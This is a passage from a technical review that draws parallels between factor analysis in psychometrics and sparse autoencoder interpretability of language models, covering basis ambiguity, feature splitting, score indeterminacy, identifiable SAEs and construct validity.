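- e₃ = ⅔d₁ + ⅔d₂ − ⅓d₃

Each new direction has length 1 (1/9 + 4/9 + 4/9 = 1), and any two are perpendicular (−2/9 − 2/9 + 4/9 = 0). The new set is the old one rotated by 180° about the diagonal between the three axes. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no old direction has an absolute cosine above 0.67 with any new one. A researcher using a cut-off of 0.7 would report that none of the three features reappeared. The best match can drop to 0.5 in four dimensions and to about 1/√m in m dimensions.

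SAE activations cannot be negative, so an SAE would need six features to cover this space, one for each direction along each axis. The highest cosine between features from the two sets of six is still 0.67. Whether training favours one set depends on the data. If the activations form a round cloud within the subspace, both sets do equally well. If each activation instead lies along d₁, d₂ or d₃, the first set needs only one active feature per vector. The second set needs three to reproduce d₁ exactly, and with only e₂ and e₃ it would miss 11 per cent of the squared length.

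Gerasimov and colleagues call this basis ambiguity. It is weaker than the freedom to rotate factors, because an SAE's sparsity rule usually favors some directions over others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on how representations correspond between models, makes the same distinction: an SAE's only exact symmetries are reordering its features and rescaling them by positive factors, but an approximate freedom can remain within a group of features that are active together.

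### Evidence that the subspace repeats

Basis ambiguity predicts that the unstable features of different runs occupy the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions they occupy, using the effective rank. It starts from the singular values s₁, s₂, …, which show how far a set of directions extends along each of its perpendicular main axes. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and

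effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.5. When the two groups had equal numbers of features, the effective rank was 0.65 times the number of dimensions for unstable features and 0.81 times for stable ones. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, those ratios correspond to effective ranks of about 500 and 620. So unstable features are less spread out than stable ones, but they still fill well over half of the space.

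The next test measured how much of the squared length of one run's unstable features lay along the main axes of another run's unstable features. Those axes captured nearly as much as the run's own main axes did. A linear classifier trained to pick out one run's unstable features by their directions also worked almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it found with the share of its "unstable" labels that were right, was around 0.7, while calling every feature unstable would have scored about 0.2. So unstable features come from a region of activation space that is much the same in every run.

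A repeated subspace does not yet show that the unstable features from different runs are different descriptions of the same content. The main axes of a set of directions X depend only on XXᵀ, which rotation leaves unchanged, like ΛΛᵀ in the factor model. But XXᵀ would also stay nearly the same if each run drew enough unstable directions at random from one fixed distribution, and each run has about 1,600. So a subspace could repeat even if the features within it were noise.

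A more direct test would use the activations, adding up the contributions of all the unstable features for each token in one run and comparing the sum with that from another run. If the runs differed only in their axes, the sums should nearly agree, because rotation leaves the total unchanged, whereas independent noise would not produce this agreement.

### Twenty features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic model with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data vector was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The team presents this result as a controlled example of basis ambiguity.

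Rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation, though. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6° on either side, which covers about a quarter of the circle. If another run placed 20 directions at random in the same plane, the chance that all of them would miss that quarter would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, so nearly every feature should have reappeared. We would expect a reappearance probability of 0.25 if the other run had only one direction in the plane.

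The paper's appendix points to a second cause. The subspaces learned by different runs were clearly more similar than a random baseline, but the match should have been much better if all the features had stayed in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also took vectors on which exactly one unstable feature was active and added that feature's contribution back to the reconstruction error, which leaves everything the stable features had not explained. The results formed clusters whose centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's own features were. So part of the missing features was in the reconstruction error, and the SAE had failed to learn them properly rather than learning rotated versions of them.

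The reason may be that the SAE does not need all 20. An average data vector contains 1.6 of them, and their sum is a point in the plane. Three well-placed directions are enough to reach every such point with non-negative activations, using two at a time. The remaining features could then point partly out of the plane without raising the loss much. Replacing the unstable directions with the cluster centres and retraining the encoder did not improve reconstruction, which fits this explanation.

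The unstable features of GPT-2, by contrast, are spread over hundreds of dimensions. In a space that large, the closest of 1,600 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.17 with it. Rotation alone could easily produce mismatches, so basis ambiguity may be a better explanation for GPT-2 than for the model meant to illustrate it.

Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises in this way, and that the exact membership of the two groups depends on the cut-offs for cosine and probability. They also found that stability need not worsen reconstruction, but they limit this finding to pooled SAEs, which draw on several runs. It does not show that a single training run could achieve the same.

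### Comparing subspaces before single factors

The practical lesson for factor analysis is to compare whole solutions before single factors, for example by using the principal angles between the subspaces they span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of A and B are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of these angles. In the three-dimensional example, these cosines are all 1, although no direction from one solution has an absolute cosine above 0.67 with any direction from the other.

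Canonical correlations serve a similar purpose for factor scores. They are the highest correlations possible between weighted sums of one set of scores and weighted sums of another, so both analyses must cover the same people. If all of them are close to 1, the two analyses differ only in their axes, and researchers can then consider which axes make more sense. If some are low, no rotation will make all the factors match.

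SAE researchers have to adapt this procedure by first choosing a group of features. A dictionary with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions normally spans the whole space, so comparing the spans of two complete dictionaries would show perfect agreement. The baseline depends on the size of the group. For two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is r/d, which is 0.02 for eight of 384 dimensions but 0.65 for 500 of 768.

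Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied principal angles to a model that predicts protein structures. Five of their features responded to known functional sites. Four detected zinc-binding sites, and one detected a particular histidine in enzymes called kinases. None of the five reappeared reliably across three seeds. For each one, they collected up to eight features per run whose activations correlated most with it, and compared the spans of these groups between runs. The average squared cosine was 0.13, which was lower than the 0.36 for features that detect a single amino acid and no higher than the average for features that had failed an interpretability test.

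The five features complicate any simple reading of the GPT-2 results. They were unstable and showed no sign of a shared subspace behind them, yet database annotations or the protein sequence confirmed what they detected. But five features are a small sample, as Jedryszek and Crook say, and they tried only one way of forming groups. That method gives much lower scores even when features repeat. The amino-acid features scored 0.85 when the researchers matched them by direction and 0.36 when they used correlated activations.

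Correlation would also miss features that split a concept between them. If two features are each active on 1 per cent of the inputs and never together, the correlation between them is only −0.01, whereas Jedryszek and Crook required an absolute correlation of at least 0.15.

### Curved concepts

Concepts divided in this way may be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined concepts whose values vary continuously or in a cycle. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle, those for years on a helix and those for temperatures along a line. Such a shape is called a manifold. Moving an activation along the manifold changed the model's output smoothly, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, so the model appears to use the shape.

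Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains it, and the same features are active all along it.
- In shattering, each feature covers one stretch, and different features are active in different places.
- In dilution, many overlapping features are active at each point, and no small group is sufficient.

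In a test on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, four of them present in each vector, capture was best when k was about four. Smaller values led to shattering, and larger ones to dilution. On Llama, five SAE designs all needed many more features than a manifold has dimensions, which puts them closest to dilution.

Shattering and dilution leave room for several equally good solutions. A circle has no natural starting point, so one run might centre its features on Monday, Tuesday and so on, and another halfway between the days. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this can explain why dictionaries differ between runs. But a circle in a plane would cause few failures at a cut-off of 0.7, because with seven evenly spaced directions, a shift of half a step leaves each one at a cosine of 0.90 with its nearest neighbours in the other run. The shift does change when the features are active, which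 could matter more to someone who relies on a "Monday" feature. For manifolds that need three or more dimensions, the cosines can fall below the cut-off.

In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues compare SAEs of different designs. The features' directions agreed only weakly, as did their activations on random text, but their activations on inputs from one manifold agreed strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SAEs share the geometric structure rather than the individual features. Some of the agreement on the manifold follows from good reconstruction, since any SAE that reconstructs a circle well has to preserve the position along it. Because the SAEs differed in design, the comparison also does not measure how much of the structure survives a change of seed alone.

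They looked for groups of related features, without knowing the concept, by fitting a model of which pairs tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after accounting for all other pairs. This recovered known groups for colours and temperature, but cosine similarity between directions did not. A comparison of subspaces between seeds could start from such groups.

### How many factors to extract

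So far, both analyses have used the same number of factors or features. That number is also a free choice, and a rotation that looks convincing with three factors may look quite different with five.

Psychologists often decide how many factors to keep by using parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965. It uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, each of which gives the variance along one main axis in units of a single test's variance. Even unrelated tests produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance. With 20 unrelated tests and 200 people, the largest would be about 1.7. Horn compared the real eigenvalues with the averages from random data of the same size, and kept only the factors whose eigenvalues exceeded those averages.

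Parallel analysis can miss factors that correlate. In the earlier example of four ability tests, the correlations are 0.64 within each pair and 0.32 between pairs, which gives eigenvalues of 2.28, 1.00, 0.36 and 0.36. The second eigenvalue of random data averages slightly more than 1, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor, although one factor cannot reproduce these correlations.

Eigenvalues don't help with SAEs, because there are only as many eigenvalues as dimensions. A possible substitute is to widen the dictionary and see whether the number of features in use levels off. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) did this with small networks of 64 neurons, trained on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be, using dictionaries from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sufficient L1 penalty, the feature count levelled off. With a weak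 penalty, it kept growing as the SAE split features into spurious parts, and a very strong penalty removed the features altogether. The number of features found therefore depends on the sparsity setting, even when the task puts a known limit on the number of meaningful features.

Lewis Goldberg suggested in 2006 that analysts need not settle on one number of components. In his top-down method, the analyst extracts a single component, then two rotated ones, then three and so on, and correlates the scores at each level with those at the next. In the four-test example, the general component at the first level correlates 0.71 with both the verbal and the quantitative component at the second, so it has split in two. A component that stays unchanged would correlate near 1 with one component at the next level. The correlations form a tree that shows broad and narrow factors together.

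### Features that split as dictionaries widen

Researchers found a similar tree when they trained SAEs of different widths. Bricken and colleagues described a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that was replaced by three features in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for ordinary text encoded in base64. They called this feature splitting.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that the feature carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise meant that the smaller SAE already represented that information. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to lower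 the error. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in the SAE with 768.

Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart. The other 879 had only 768 possible partners, so at least 111 of them shared a partner with another feature. Widening a dictionary therefore adds new features as well as splitting old ones.

A larger SAE can also merge features. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, with two active for each object, but nine features such as "blue square" need only one active. If sparsity is all that counts, a larger SAE will learn the nine. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The method resembles Thurstone's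 second-order factors, except that it works on directions instead of correlations between scores. The second SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so many large-SAE features are partly combinations, but much of the variance remains unexplained.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the width to suit the task. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, a well-trained SAE of limited size will recover the most common ones, and a larger SAE will recover those and more. The proof also assumes a suitable level of sparsity and enough variety in how the features combine.

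They tested the prediction on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. For each model, they compared an SAE with 4,096 features to five larger SAEs, with up to 131,072 features. In one model, 73 per cent of the smaller SAE's features had a match in all five larger ones, and in the other, 69 per cent did. Each size was trained separately, so these features persisted across training runs as well as sizes. The result is consistent with Leask and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs add features, and suggests that they also keep most of the old ones.

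The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should eventually return. Peng and colleagues found examples among features for words' first letters. In an SAE with 512 features, the feature for words starting with "a" fired on 96 per cent of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature fired on only 24 per cent, because a new "ab" feature had taken over most of the rest. In the largest SAEs, a feature for all words starting with "a" appeared again. But these SAEs were allowed 128 active features per text, while the small ones were allowed 32. When the small SAEs were also allowed 128, the drop disappeared. Peng and colleagues therefore suspect that splitting comes mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

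Dictionary width has no uniform effect on agreement between seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs on layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 22 to 9 per cent when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6 to 47 per cent. All of these were TopK SAEs, so wider dictionaries are not consistently less stable even within one design.

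A version of Goldberg's method for SAEs would vary width and sparsity, with several seeds at each setting, and trace where a feature appears whole, splits or merges with others. If a feature appears at only one combination of width and sparsity, a researcher should be as wary of it as a psychologist would be of a factor that appears only when the analysis extracts exactly seven factors.

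## Scores that stay uncertain after the loadings are fixed

Even if an analyst has chosen a rotation and knows every loading and unique variance exactly, more than one set of factor scores will satisfy the model perfectly. Psychologists call this factor score indeterminacy. It is separate from rotation, since it occurs even with a single factor, when there is nothing to rotate. Steiger stresses in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* that it is not a sampling problem either, so testing more students does not reduce it.

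### More unknowns than tests

In the common factor model, m factors and p unique parts produce p test scores. Each student therefore has p known values and m + p unknown ones. With four tests and one factor, there are four equations in five unknowns. An analyst could give a student almost any factor score and still reproduce the test scores by adjusting the unique parts.

The model limits the scores of the group as a whole. A single factor must have a variance of 1 and must correlate with each test at that test's loading. The unique parts must not correlate with the factor or with each other. Infinitely many sets of scores meet all these requirements.

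Take four tests that each have a loading of 0.6, and so a unique variance of 0.64. The best linear estimate of a student's factor score is

ξ̂ = 0.288 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

Across students, this estimate has a variance of 0.692, while the factor needs a variance of 1. To supply the missing 0.308, the analyst can add any variable s that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and does not correlate with the tests:

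ξ′ = ξ̂ + √0.308 s = ξ̂ + 0.555s

The new scores have the right variance. They correlate with each test at 0.6, because s contributes nothing to that correlation. The covariance between the unique parts of any two tests is 0.36 − 0.36 − 0.36 + 0.36 = 0, as the model requires. With several factors, the construction is

ξ′ = ξ̂ + C^½ s, where C = Φ − ΦΛᵀ(ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹ΛΦ

C is the covariance matrix of the part of the factors that the tests cannot predict.

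Reversing the sign of s gives another valid set of scores. The two sets can rank students differently:

| Student | Average test score | Best estimate | s | Score using s | Score using −s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.0 | 1.71 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.92 | −0.5 | 0.65 | 1.20 |

The values of s could come from a random number generator, or from shoe size if it were unrelated to the four tests. Using shoe size would give "ability" scores that correlate with it at 0.555 and still fit the test data perfectly.

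### How different two valid sets can be

In 1955 Louis Guttman worked out how far apart two valid sets of scores can be. Let ρ be the correlation between the best estimate and the factor. Two sets that use s and −s share the estimate, which has a variance of ρ², and have opposite values for the remaining 1 − ρ². Their correlation is therefore

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

No two valid sets can correlate less than this. For n tests that all have the same loading λ on one factor,

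ρ² = nλ² / (1 + (n − 1)λ²)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, with λ² as the reliability of a single test. For loadings of 0.6 it gives:

| Number of tests | ρ² | Lowest correlation between valid sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Peeters gives a geometric example. If ρ² is 0.5, the estimate correlates with the factor at 0.71, which many researchers would consider strong. As vectors, the estimate and the factor are 45° apart. But another valid factor can lie 45° away on the opposite side of the estimate, so the two factors are perpendicular and their scores are uncorrelated.

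Guttman's figure is a worst case. If two analysts each drew their own random s, their scores would correlate at ρ², which is 0.69 with four tests.

Peeters expects scores on higher-order factors to be especially uncertain, because each of these factors depends on only a few lower-order ones. The four ability tests correlate 0.64 within each pair and 0.32 between pairs. If a general factor relates equally to verbal and quantitative ability, its ρ² is 0.56, so two valid sets of general ability scores could correlate as low as 0.12. Thurstone's proposal to reconcile the theories of intelligence through second-order factors therefore leaves students' general ability poorly determined, at least with so few tests.

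### One true score or many

The debate began when Wilson reviewed Spearman's 1927 book on human abilities and pointed out that several variables could serve as Spearman's general factor, g. In the 1980s David Bartholomew argued that the problem was ordinary statistical uncertainty, which psychometricians had misunderstood.

Bartholomew, Knott and Moustaki (2011), in *The normal linear factor model*, describe the data as arising in two steps. One selects a person, who has a definite factor score, then samples test scores from the distribution for that factor score. Given the test scores, the model yields a probability distribution for the factor score, called the posterior. For student A, the posterior is normal with mean 1.15 and standard deviation 0.555, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the factor score lies between 0.07 and 2.24. Bartholomew and colleagues warn that the usual equation,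 x = Λξ + ε in the notation used here, encourages people to confuse random variables with the values they take.

Michael Maraun took the opposite view in 1996, in a journal debate whose commentators remained sharply divided. He argued that a common factor is any variable that satisfies the model's equations, and infinitely many variables do. On this view, student A has no single true score to be uncertain about, and the idea of one comes from how people talk about factors rather than from the equations.

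Both sides accept the mathematics. Drawing a score for each student at random from the posterior gives ξ̂ + 0.555s, which is one of the rival sets. The two sides disagree about whether one of those sets is the true one, and the answer may depend on what researchers know apart from the test scores. Steiger mentions electrodes that record the brain's response to a sound. The sources of the signals exist whether or not anyone records them, so it makes sense to treat their strength as a definite but uncertain quantity. Maraun's objection is much stronger for a single verbal ability, because the evidence for it comes largely from correlations among tests, and every rival set fits those equally well.

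Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should report the uncertainty, but denies that this solves the problem. Even the best estimates of the scores violate the model's assumptions about factors, because they vary too little and correlate with the estimated unique parts.

### Adding more variables

Piaggio showed in the 1930s that the indeterminate part of g disappears as the number of tests grows to infinity. Peeters proves a more general version for several factors, under three main conditions:

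- The number of factors stays finite.
- Each factor continues to load on a fixed share of the variables.
- The nonzero loadings, measured relative to the unique variances, do not shrink towards zero.

The posterior then narrows to a single point, and all valid sets of scores become the same. Peeters concludes that the factor model may not suit traditional questionnaires but works well for data with hundreds or thousands of variables.

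Steiger calls earlier arguments of this kind circular because they assume that future tests will depend on the same factors as the present ones. Steiger expects that, in practice, new tests will bring in new factors. This objection applies less to tests that already exist. If 40 existing tests fit one factor with loadings of 0.6, any two valid sets of scores correlate at 0.91 or more. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that a large collection of tests will fit a small number of factors.

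Peeters also links indeterminacy to posterior collapse, a known failure of variational autoencoders. These networks encode each input as a probability distribution over hidden variables instead of a list of single values. In posterior collapse, the distribution becomes the same for every input, so the hidden variables carry no information. This corresponds to a ρ² of 0 and a Guttman minimum of −1 in a factor model, so two valid sets of scores could be exact opposites.

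Peeters argues that posterior collapse, which many researchers blame on how the networks are trained, is a form of factor indeterminacy. Peeters also argues that stacking generative layers makes it worse, because each higher layer has fewer variables below it to depend on. The linear model shows that collapse can happen without any fault in training. However, the argument about deeper networks is a thought experiment, and it does not rule out training problems as a cause in particular cases.

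### Why SAEs need a different solution

An SAE does not meet the conditions of Peeters's theorem, which assumes fewer than half as many factors as variables. A typical SAE for GPT-2 has 16,384 features and only 768 activation dimensions. Suppose we treat its dictionary as a matrix of loadings, with uncorrelated features and no reconstruction error. The features' ρ² values then sum to the number of dimensions, so they average 768/16,384 = 0.047. For a feature with that value, Guttman's minimum is −0.91. A base model with more dimensions would not raise the average if the dictionary grew in proportion.

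That calculation uses the correlations but not sparsity. Adding a random component to every feature would make thousands of features active at once, so the sparsity rule excludes nearly all the alternative scores that Guttman's method produces. If the dictionary meets the spark condition, an exact reconstruction with at most k active features has only one possible code. Sparsity can therefore reduce the uncertainty in SAE codes, as a large number of variables does for factor scores. But real SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly, and two quite different sparse codes may reconstruct them about equally well.

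An SAE's encoder hides this uncertainty by returning a single code. Steiger distinguishes factors from components, which an analyst calculates directly from the observed variables. The code is like a component because the encoder calculates it directly from the model's activations, so the only doubt is whether it is the right code.

### Two codes from one dictionary

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with identical dictionaries can produce different codes. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder with at most k active features, there is another encoder that reconstructs every input equally well but activates different features on some inputs.

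The proof relies on having more directions in a plane than are needed to span it. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). With k = 2, the vector (1.2, 1.7) has at least two exact codes:

- 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.7 × (0, 1)
- 0.52 × (0.894, 0.447) + 1.64 × (0.447, 0.894)

These codes share no active features. An encoder could use either pair, and neither the dictionary nor the reconstruction would show which was right.

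The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. In the formal proof, all the directions lie in a single k-dimensional subspace, so an SAE with k = 40 and such a dictionary could represent only 40 of 768 dimensions. Still, a real dictionary might contain small groups of features that cause the same problem locally, like the 20 features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in one plane.

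### A condition that nearly fixes the codes

To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues adapt the restricted isometry property, a condition from research on recovering sparse signals. It requires the length of a reconstruction to be close to the length of its code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

When the active directions are perpendicular, δ is 0. Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 give a δ of 0.8.

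This limits how much two codes can differ. If z and z′ both reconstruct an activation to within a distance r, then Dz and Dz′ are at most 2r apart. Applying the left-hand inequality to the difference between the codes gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2r / √(1 − δ)

With r = 0.1, the codes can differ by at most 0.2 if the directions involved are perpendicular, and by at most 0.45 if δ is 0.8. When δ reaches 1, as it does with four directions in a plane, their difference has no limit.

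The original property covers every possible combination of k features, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the combinations made up of all the features active in either of two observed codes. They prove that if two SAEs meet this approximate condition and have low reconstruction error, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, apart from order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

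The theorem also assumes that features occur in varied enough combinations and with varied enough activations. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help write the proofs in Lean, a proof checker, and found that their original assumption about activations was too weak. That assumption required one sufficiently varied batch of codes for each combination of active features. But the proof compares two SAEs, so the codes must still vary enough among inputs that also share a combination in the other SAE. A stronger assumption repaired the proof.

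The guarantee is probably loose for real SAEs. On Pythia-160M, with activations scaled to a length of 1, an SAE trained to meet the condition had an average squared error of 0.179, or a distance of about 0.42. Even with perpendicular directions, two codes could differ by up to 0.85 under the simple limit above, almost as much as their own length. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the condition helps in practice.

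### What the condition achieved

Nelson and colleagues added three changes to a TopK SAE, one at a time. They first let activations be negative, so that one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty that pushes co-active directions towards being perpendicular, and called the result an identifiable SAE (iSAE). Finally, they replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. All the SAEs had 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with k = 40 on real activations.

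After the features are matched between seeds, agreement is the number active in both codes divided by the number active in either. The codes in the last column come from a greedy search, which adds one feature at a time, instead of from the encoder.

| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) | Pythia-160M, greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
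| Negative activations allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Penalty added (iSAE) | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

An overlap of 0.40 means two TopK codes for the same token share roughly 23 of their 40 active features. The matched dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.81, so comparing directions alone would have made these SAEs look much more alike.

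The synthetic results overstate how much the changes help on real data. The true codes in that test contained negative values, which a TopK SAE can represent only by learning two features for each true one, and it did not have room for that. On Pythia-160M, most of the improvement also came from allowing negative activations. The penalty reduced the overlap between the encoders' codes from 0.63 to 0.53, although it raised the overlap under greedy search. On DINOv2, it raised both overlaps. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction on both models but the lowest overlap.

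Overlap counts every active feature equally, however small its activation. With negative activations allowed, two codes on Pythia-160M differed by only about a fifth of a code's length, so most of the features that differed must have had small activations. This is less of a concern for someone who reads only the strongest features than for someone who needs to know whether a particular feature is active at all.

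On both real models, the encoders agreed more than the greedy searches did, but this doesn't necessarily make the encoders' codes more accurate. Two encoders may agree because they use the same shortcut. Greedy search may also magnify small differences between dictionaries, since one different early choice affects all the later ones.

### Solving for each code

Choi and colleagues measured how much of the error in codes comes from the encoder. They generated a million vectors from known dictionaries, with about 60 active features per vector, and trained SAEs on them. They then kept the learned dictionaries but replaced the encoders' code for each vector with one found by optimization. Code recovery is the correlation between the learned and true activations of matched features.

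| SAE | True features | Dictionary recovery | Code recovery, encoder | Code recovery, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the vector and the dictionary together almost determine the code, and most of the error comes from the encoder. More computation can correct this error. But even the best possible estimate of a factor score leaves part of it unknown, because computation cannot recover information that the tests don't contain. More computation also does little for an SAE with a poor dictionary, as the fourth row shows.

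Encoder errors may harm the dictionary as well, because training adjusts each direction according to the codes. Choi and colleagues therefore remove the encoder altogether in their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). For each activation, it searches for the non-negative code a that minimises

½‖x − Da − b‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The second term is the L1 penalty. If x − b is exactly twice one feature's direction and λ is 0.5, the penalty shrinks that feature's best code from 2 to 1.5 when no other feature is active. ConSDL corrects this shrinkage by keeping the same active features and solving for their codes again without the penalty. It then updates the dictionary while holding the codes fixed, and discourages similar directions among features that are active together.

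Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on four image and language models, at three dictionary widths and three sparsity levels. Between seeds, ConSDL's directions had an average cosine of 0.84 and its activations an average correlation of 0.78, which are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent higher than the averages for the six designs. Compared with the best of the six on each measure, the gains were only 1.9 and 13.3 per cent. ConSDL therefore improved activations more than directions, as one would expect if encoders are the weak point.

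But optimizing the codes was not enough by itself. On Pythia-160M, a version without the other two steps had an average cosine of only 0.29, and 9,767 of its 12,288 features were dead. Correcting the shrinkage raised the cosine to 0.84 and left no dead features. ConSDL also takes more compute to train than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

Choi and colleagues' synthetic data offer some support for using agreement between seeds as a guide to accuracy. Across methods and settings, agreement between dictionaries correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary, and agreement between codes correlated at 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. But recovery ranged from near-perfect to almost none across these settings, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The data were also built as sparse sums of fixed directions, and real activations may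 not have that structure. Choi and colleagues say that agreement does not establish recovery.

Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds mixes differences between the dictionaries with uncertainty about the code. A closer counterpart to Guttman's minimum would use one trained dictionary and search, for each activation, for the code that differs most from the encoder's while being equally sparse and reconstructing the activation equally well. If a feature were active in every code that met these conditions, its activation would be well determined for that input. If it were active in only some of them, the output of a monitor that used the feature could depend on which code the encoder produced.

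## Why a repeatable factor or feature may still not be real

Even if SAE training improved until every run returned the same features and the same codes, researchers could still be wrong about what those features are. Nineteenth-century scientists could measure skulls quite consistently, and some of them took skull size as a measure of intelligence. Psychologists call a measure valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. Validity requires some reliability, because the attenuation formula implies that a very unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything, but even a perfectly reliable score can be invalid.

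### Validity as a network of predictions

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a psychological construct gets its meaning from its predicted relations to other things, which they called a nomological network. Scores for verbal ability, for example, should correlate strongly with essay marks and less strongly with arithmetic. If a prediction fails, the test may be poor, the theory may be wrong or the study may be flawed. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, favours this approach for language models because it tests only whether the measurements fit together as predicted and does not require the construct to exist as a thing.

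In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant evidence). Suppose a feature labelled "deception" correlates at 0.35 with human ratings of how deceptive a text is, and at 0.60 with ratings of how formal it is. The label would be wrong even if every SAE run returned this feature.

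A measure also has to work the same way in every group that it compares, a property that psychologists call measurement invariance. To express it, they add a constant τ (tau) to the factor model for a single test:

x = τ + λξ + ε

Suppose two groups of students are equally good at arithmetic, but one group takes the test in a second language. At every level of ability, this group scores half a standard deviation lower on word problems, so τ differs between the groups. Retest reliability could be high in both groups, but comparing their average scores would be misleading. Psychologists usually check first whether the groups have the same pattern of loadings, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether the constants are equal.

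A monitor that flags a text whenever a feature's activation exceeds 2 needs the same kind of invariance. If harmful requests produce an average activation of 3 in English and 1.5 in Welsh, the monitor will miss many of the Welsh ones, even if the feature is stable across seeds.

Peng and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on different texts find the same directions. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections, some of which shared datasets. Between any two collections, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched at a cosine of 0.7. For PCA, the figure was at most 15 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent. PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate components that have nearly equal variance. Still, many SAE directions do not depend on one particular collection of texts.

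### The charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reifying the general factor of intelligence, g, by treating a summary of correlations as a thing in the head. He imagined tracking five quantities over ten years: his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of a pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. All five rise, so they correlate strongly and have a strong first principal component, but that component has no useful physical meaning. Gould also argued that g cannot be a thing because Thurstone's rotation makes it disappear.

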